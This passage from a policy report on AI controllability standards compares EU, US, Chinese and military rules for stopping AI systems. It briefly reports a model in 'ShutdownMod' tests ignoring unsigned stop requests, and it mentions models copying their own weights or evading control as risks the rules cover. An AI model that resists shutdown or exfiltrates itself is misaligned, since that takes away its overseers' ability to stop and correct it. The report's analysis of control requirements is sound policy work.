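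| Perseverance's landing software | The software is free of certain internal faults | The physical landing |
| lean-zip | Every file survives compression and decompression unchanged | Faults in the computer's memory |

Nobody has proved that a leading language model will itself obey a stop command. The closest precedent for proving that a stop circuit is safe from such a model is HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. HACMS put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, and Ammann reports that they withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. In one exercise, the attackers began with control of the aircraft's camera computer and could not reach the flight controls. A drone's stop circuit needs the same isolation from the AI model that steers it. The HACMS attackers were human, so a defence ministry should repeat the exercise with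 AI agents as capable as those that broke into AISI's simulated network.

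## Standards for civilian AI

Civilian AI laws usually require that people be able to do a particular thing with a system, or that its developer publish a plan, and leave the details to standards committees and developers. They don't require formal proofs, and most don't set a maximum failure rate. One of the clearest control requirements is in the EU AI Act, which obliges companies to give people a way to stop certain systems.

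### From Article 14 to a test

The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or a safety component in a gas network. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Deployers are the organisations that use them. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

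1. Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults.
2. Stay aware that they may rely on its output too much.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop or how often the stop may fail. Its only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

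To test for the fifth ability, a provider needs to know how fast people must react. If an AI system protects a gas network by adjusting its valves, for example, people might have only 90 seconds before a wrong adjustment raises the pressure to a dangerous level. The European draft standard on human oversight has a clause on this "reaction timeframe", according to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. The draft also divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event.

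A review after the event would come too late for a system that controls heating valves. If control-room staff need 60 seconds to notice an alert and decide what to do, the system has 30 seconds left to reach a safe state. Closing every valve would cut off people's heating, so the safe state might be control by a simple mechanical regulator. Fault trials during ordinary shifts would show how often staff respond within 60 seconds.

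The draft has clauses on overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and cases where it isn't technically possible for people to intervene in real time. It also has requirements for overriding a system, reversing its output and moving it to a safe state. It is unlikely to set a specific time, such as two seconds, because it covers uses as different as gas valves and job applications.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider could accept one missed stop in 100 while another accepted only one in 10,000, and both could meet the standard if they justified their choice. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, so the provider of the gas network's AI system would assess it itself.

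*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and have to be repeated for each setting. For example, a checklist would record that a control room has a stop button, but only an experiment would show whether the staff press it in time.

### Unfinished standards and postponed dates

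Providers don't have to use European standards, but they have a strong incentive to do so. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write and publish the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each one against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the provider meets the parts of the law the standard covers, though they can still challenge the presumption with evidence.

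By early December 2026, the standards most relevant to control were at very different stages.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft open for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft open for comment from May 2026, with publication forecast for May 2027 |
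| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |

These details come from Digital Policy Alert, iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, DIN, and a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The first finished standard, which CEN and CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers how a provider organises its work. It supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Complying with it therefore creates no presumption that anyone can stop the system.

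The standards were originally due in April 2025, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a reader of the oversight draft found a dangerous gap in the safe-state clause, providers might be able to use the faulty version until the committee replaced it. Meanwhile, some national authorities have written their own guidance, including Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025).

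Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include the duty on human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the standards were not ready, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Systems on the market before those dates need to comply only if their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell one gas network system in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

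The amendments also relaxed the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems remains.

### Machines, cars and aircraft

The warehouse robot no longer falls directly under Article 14 of the AI Act. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Embodied AI* that the overlap between the Act and the EU's machinery rules created "confusing and tangled requirements". The 2026 amendments address this by leaving most AI requirements for machines to the Machinery Regulation, which becomes binding on 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The Commission must add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI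 Act's standards to show that a high-risk machine conforms.

Not every machine with AI counts as high-risk. The amended definition of a safety component covers AI intended to prevent harm and AI whose failure would endanger people. Software that only finds faster routes for a robot has no safety function, but it could still qualify as a safety component if a bad route might send the robot into a worker.

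Machinery standards are much more specific about stopping than Article 14. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to override the machine's other functions, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The stop function must have fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 38 years of continuous operation. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

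| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power and then loses power |
| 2 | The machine stops but keeps its power |

The machinery standard requires an emergency stop to use category 0 or 1. The warehouse robot can use category 1. For a drone in the air, category 0 would cut power to the rotors, and hovering resembles category 2, which the standard doesn't allow for an emergency stop. A drone standard would therefore need a different rule to be safe.

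There is no universal time limit for stopping, since a heavy press and a small robot can't stop equally fast. Manufacturers measure each machine's stopping time and keep people far enough away. ISO 13855, which covers the placing of safeguards, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. In the two seconds the warehouse robot takes to stop, someone walking towards it covers 3.2 metres and the robot covers 2.5, so the two must start at least 5.7 metres apart.

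Automated driving has some of the most exact rules on transferring control. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request, which it must intensify within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. Normally, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

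At the maximum speed of 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while braking. It stops after about 19 seconds, before the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would have taken over. The car could not meet a two-second limit for stopping from that speed, because it would have to brake at about 18 metres per second squared, well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Even after a 19-second stop, a car standing in a motorway lane may be in danger from the traffic behind it.

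Aviation regulators face a harder problem with machine learning, because engineers can't trace each behaviour of a neural network to a written requirement. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, test the trained model on separate data, and check that the version running on the aircraft behaves the same way. The guidance doesn't cover systems that continue learning in flight. The 2026 amendments require the EU to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes several types of aviation rules, but they don't relax the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

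International committees are also trying to connect AI with the older discipline of functional safety, which deals with systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. ISO and IEC were still developing their TS 22440 series on this in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Their 2024 report, TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function. A robot's AI model belongs in the least demanding group if the robot's stop signal bypasses the model and the model can't interfere with it. A drone's model that chooses where to land after a stop command would belong in the most demanding group.

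IEEE 7009, published in 2024 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. The project behind it aimed to provide ways to measure how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. Because the scale is voluntary, it could help buyers compare robots but can't prevent the sale of those with weaker ratings.

### General-purpose models

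General-purpose models have no physical safety parts to test, so the rules for them mostly concern what developers must assess and report. The EU's Code of Practice for such models, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable ones. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

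This definition is nearly testable, but the Code doesn't say how reliably people must be able to shut a model down. A developer that signs the Code divides each risk into tiers, decides which tiers are acceptable and promises not to proceed if the risk is too high. The Code is more exact about reporting. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's control.

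Developers can rely on the Code to show that they meet their obligations, but the 2026 amendments confirm that following it gives no presumption of conformity. The EU's AI Office can investigate AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It may enter business premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs it.

US state laws rely more on published plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical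 safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a requirement, though a vague one, for the model itself, but the final law left it out. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

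None of the three laws requires a model to stop on command. A developer whose model ignored one stop command in ten could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework, following it and reporting any incidents the law covers. It could also loosen the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its published framework, but does much less about a weak framework unless the auditor can judge the framework itself.

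The plans sometimes restrict release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

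These conditions are stricter than anything in the state laws, but the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it meets them. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas a carmaker must meet brake standards regardless of what its competitors sell.

### China's standards and US work on agents

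"Controllable" has at least two meanings in Chinese policy. In the phrase "independent and controllable", it usually means that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers for a technology, so a chip can be controllable even if nobody can stop the machine it runs. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI use the word more as an engineer would. They say that people should be able to withdraw from an interaction with an AI system or suspend its operation at any time, and that AI should always remain under human control. The second version of the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, adds a principle on preventing loss of control, but neither document specifies how quickly a system must stop.

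A 2024 Chinese technical document on generative AI services sets numerical requirements for chatbot answers. Testers must ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Because the document limits both kinds of error, a model can't pass by refusing everything. A stop requirement should also limit both kinds of error.

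These tests are mainly for controlling content, including political content, and a model could pass them all and still ignore a stop command. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover control during operation, but it is unclear from the promise whether they will include a test for it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Reliable identities would help an agent recognise a stop command from its real operator, though they would not make it obey. Recognising that the command came from the real operator made a large difference in the *ShutdownMod* tests.

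NIST's voluntary 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* comes closer to a control requirement. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended. An organisation using agents would still have to decide how quickly this must happen and what to do about programs an agent has already started.

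### Paperwork and technical requirements

Critics complain that process standards mainly certify paperwork. The European timetable gives them some support, since a standard for quality management reached the Official Journal before the one on human oversight was finished. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, by a member of the European working group on risk management, called it a disservice to recommend countermeasures without understanding their effects. The essay proposed that regulators instead require that people be able to predict what a model will do from its internal states, guarantee limits on its failures, and correct it or shut it down at any time.

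Nobody could have certified a leading model against the first two demands when the essay appeared, and nobody can now. A law requiring them would have banned such models. The essay's author might have accepted a ban, but most legislators would not have. A process standard can at least require developers to look for hazards that no committee has thought of.

The other defence of process standards is that committees work too slowly to write technical ones. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, and the logging standard is forecast for May 2027. Moving that draft from consultation to publication will alone have taken a year. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows about tenfold in a year. A 2023 requirement for a particular kind of content filter would have done little to control agents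 that operate computers.

This argument is stronger against rules that prescribe methods than against rules that prescribe results. The emergency stop requirement still applies after the change from relays to software because it describes what the machine must do. Regulators can also revise numerical limits. Regulation 157 originally limited cars to 60 kilometres per hour, and governments agreed to raise the limit to 130 about two years later.

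A comparable rule would set a time limit for bringing an agent to a safe state, although the limit would have to depend on the task. Assessors could test today's agents against it and repeat the same test when the developer replaced the model.

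## Standards for military AI

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, such as a drone that an army buys for combat. According to the Act's preamble, this is because member states are responsible for their own national security and because the law of armed conflict is better suited to regulating weapons. The exclusion ends when the use changes, so the Act would apply if a police force borrowed the drone to watch a demonstration. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

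Armed forces must obey the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. It bans attacks on civilians and requires many states to check that each new weapon is lawful, but it doesn't specify how quickly a machine must stop or how often it may fail. Defence ministries mostly set those limits themselves, for weapons that they also buy and use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

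The US rules are among the most detailed any government has published. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop to approve each attack, though many people read it that way. It allows autonomous weapons and explains how developers can get one approved. A commander may exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that judgment didn't require manual control. Article 36's version of meaningful human control is much stricter, since it requires a human to start every attack.

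The directive's most testable rule is that a weapon must complete each engagement within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends the armed patrol drone to attack tanks inside a square five kilometres wide until 14:30. The drone's missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target, and a tank driving at 15 metres per second can cover 300 metres in that time. The drone must therefore not fire at a tank that is heading for the edge of the square and is less than 300 metres from it, and it can't fire at anything after 14:29:40. If an enemy jams the radio, the drone can't get its operator's permission to continue, so it has to break off the attack. The robotic vehicle described by Hepworth and colleagues, which took an unapproved detour when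 its message didn't get through, would break a rule of this kind.

However, the commander chooses the limits. The directive would apply in the same way to a drone given a week to search a whole province.

The directive is less exact about stopping a system. It requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, and "transparent feedback on system status", which the officer in the F/A-18 shootdown did not have, but it sets no deadline for a stop. Only a weapon that the department classes as "operator-supervised" must allow someone to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A drone that nobody can contact after launch could belong to another class, and so be exempt from that requirement.

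Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, the department's testing director can order further tests of any new operating state. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system moves between states, may require testers to repeat the operational tests on the whole weapon. If the warehouse robot were a weapon, letting it restart by itself after a halt would be such a change.

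The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but sets no maximum failure rate. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. For hardware and software safety, it refers to MIL-STD-882E, which also lets officials decide whether to accept a risk.

### Senior reviews and exemptions

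Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they check that tests have shown the weapon performs as designed. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires both reviews again.

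Whether the patrol drone needs these reviews depends on what it does.

| Use | Category | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks one truck, and the drone follows it and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone attacks any enemy tank it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drone shoots down missiles in a mass attack on a staffed base, and an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised defence | No |
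| The drone can only disable vehicles' electronics, without lethal or physical force | Autonomous | No |
| The drone carries only cameras and reports what it sees | Outside the directive | No |

A Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that killed the F/A-18 pilot, would probably qualify for the base-defense exemption. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver doesn't remove the testing requirements. Everyone who reviews a weapon or advises the reviewers works for the government.

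The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms. It therefore excludes AI agents that break into enemy networks, even though the agents in AISI's tests needed no human help for most of a day. It also excludes the surveillance drones in Sahoo's invented mission, which could supply false targets to an armed aircraft. If a person then selects one of those targets, the aircraft counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update to the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

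### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also replaced NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department has issued a revised directive, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy, though parts of it may be out of date.

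The order to revise it mentions respect for the chain of command but not human judgment. Elsewhere, NSPM-11 tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test rigorously, but it doesn't explain which barriers are unnecessary. A classified annex, due by the same date, may contain some of the new rules.

Two other parts of NSPM-11 could bring military rules closer to civilian ones. The memorandum called for a policy on AI in national security systems that is consistent, as far as appropriate, with the rules for other government AI. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verification, which they may publish "where appropriate". Published methods would let outsiders compare how drones and warehouse robots are tested for whether they can be stopped.

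Congress may limit the Pentagon's power to change its rules on human judgment. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a US Senate committee had approved provisions on human judgment in its defence bill for 2027. The provisions would bind the department only if they survived in a final bill that both houses passed and the president signed. A law would protect the requirement much more than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive itself.

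Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the order within a week. In a letter of 12 June, he warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). US forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and a host government might withdraw these after an accident. This would give an adversary a reason to cause an accident deliberately, for instance by feeding false data to a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked about software that recommends targets, which the directive may not cover when a human makes the final choice.

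NSPM-11 argues for speed. It says bureaucracy under earlier administrations kept troops from getting the most advanced technology, while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument in September for a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of October 2027 for the command to be operating.

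Delay can also get soldiers killed if they have to do a dangerous job that a drone could have done. Weapon reviews also can't keep up with changes in software. But NSPM-11 doesn't name any weapon that Directive 3000.09 held up, and many defensive systems are already exempt from review. Gallego's letter has a similar weakness, since nobody outside the department could know in June what the revision would remove. The Patriot shootdowns support Gallego's side somewhat more, because they involved a system the Army had decades of experience with.

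### Suppliers and control points

NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is similar to the two conditions in TS 8200, but NSPM-11 also specifies who must not have control. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* words this more broadly, covering every "entity, commercial or otherwise" and any modification, material or not. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

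No contract can literally achieve this. An enemy can disable a drone by shooting it down, and a supplier forbidden to switch off a model may still be able to do so. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can withdraw it at any time. If the ministry runs its own copy on an isolated network, the supplier can affect it only through its original training and later updates. Running an isolated copy is safer for a weapon, because a switch at the supplier's headquarters would give intruders another control point to attack, and an operator who needs to stop a drone shouldn't have to depend on the supplier.

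Anthropic sought assurances from the government that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still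 stood in mid-November.

One argument for the government's position is that a commander has to know that a system will work when a mission begins. Another is that elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than companies, answer for how the country uses force. A supplier that can shape a model's behaviour during training might also build in refusals that nobody discovers until the model is used in combat.

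Anthropic has argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The *ShutdownMod* tests, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 often ignored unsigned stop requests, partly support this. A supplier usually knows more about such faults than the customer does. If both sides write a limit on use into the contract, the commander can read it and plan around it, which makes it quite different from secret sabotage.

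The government has the better case on who should be able to change or disable a weapon in the field. But a company that asks for limits on use isn't necessarily likely to interfere with its product. A standard could treat the two questions separately. The ministry would hold the stop command and approve every update, and the supplier would have to report, within, say, 24 hours, any fault that affects stopping. The ministry would then have to ground the drones until someone had fixed the fault or shown that it didn't matter.

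### NATO, Britain and China

Directive 3000.09 incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO adopted a very similar principle in 2021, which adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" and treats deactivation as an example of the steps people must be able to take. Neither principle sets a time limit for stopping a system. Both also refer only to unintended behaviour, but an operator may need to stop a drone that is working as intended because civilians have walked into the area.

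Britain's *JSP 936*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, covers more than the US Directive 3000.09. Its mandatory part applies to AI across the ministry, including office software and unarmed systems, such as a surveillance drone that would fall outside the US directive. It also makes named senior officers responsible for that AI.

The British government has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under its 2022 policy, this can mean real-time supervision or simply control through limits that people set before a mission. Article 36's objection to Britain's earlier promise of human control therefore applies to this wording too.

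China's stated position is the most definite about humans being able to stop a weapon. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable. Humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, operates entirely without human control, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

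A drone whose radio link an enemy can jam does not meet the "at any time" condition, so on paper this condition is stricter than the US rule. But the ban would cover almost no weapons, because a weapon seems to need all five features to be unacceptable. An army could add an off switch that works only on the ground and argue that the ban no longer applies to its weapon. Most weapons would then be neither clearly acceptable nor clearly banned. China has not published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09 on how it tests and approves its weapons, so outsiders can't tell how it applies the distinction.

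### Nuclear launch

Governments have come closer to requiring a human in the loop for nuclear weapons than for any other weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Russia did not join either statement.

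The 2022 pledge covers more than the 2024 statement because it includes the information leaders act on. If an AI system reported a hundred incoming missiles and a president had only a few minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but automation bias could reduce it to little more than confirming the computer's report. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five US missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have been much larger. The 2022 pledge should protect that kind of check, but the 2024 statement may not.

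No outside authority enforces these political commitments. In the United States, guidance issued with NSM-25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from such decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and that guidance, so the prohibition has probably lapsed unless a classified document restores it. In the defence act for 2025, Congress had separately made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

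The safe default for a ballistic missile launch is that nothing happens unless a human acts. Nobody can recall the missile after launch, so a stop requirement like the drone's would be useless, and all control has to come before firing.

### The Geneva talks

The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts has been working on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2024.

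The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as limits on the types of target, on where and how long the weapon operates, and on how many attacks it can carry out by itself. The weapon should also be unable to make significant changes to its own mission without human intervention.

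The draft's measure on stopping a weapon is for states to ensure that people can deactivate it "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can contact after launch would satisfy the measure if it destroyed itself when its battery ran low six hours later. The draft sets no time limit for "timely", although a country could adopt two seconds for the weapon lock in its own rules.

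The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report describes LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, a network of sensors might count as part of a weapon because it could supply a target, and states might then have to review its legality. The international text could therefore cover an unarmed surveillance drone, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

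Governments read the agreed text differently. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the references to control set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control of a weapon. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

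The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, took a similar view of the July draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's requirements for human control, realistic testing, and adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon selects and attacks targets. It asked for two additions, one of which is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

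The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives. A stop command could prevent that attack only if someone noticed the change in time.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument and lets governments decide later whether it should be binding. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

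Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

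Russia and the United States are right that existing law applies whatever technology a soldier uses, an argument they had also made together before the conference, as ThePrint reported in March. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful whether a person or a computer picks the target.

Supporters of a treaty, however, have the better argument on control. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. It does not require that every weapon can be stopped, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while an autonomous drone may search for hours, during which much more can change. A rule on timely deactivation would therefore add something to existing law, provided the experts remove the "and/or" or at least set a short limit on how long a weapon may operate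 out of contact.

If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the convention had failed to produce a ban. Those treaties changed many countries' practices, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one.

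## Proposals for one set of standards based on risk tiers

Most of the laws described so far depend on who uses an AI system and for what purpose, so some rules can stop applying to a model when a company sells it to an army. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a single scheme based on what a system can do. The proposal makes no exception for armed forces, but it doesn't mention them either.

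### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

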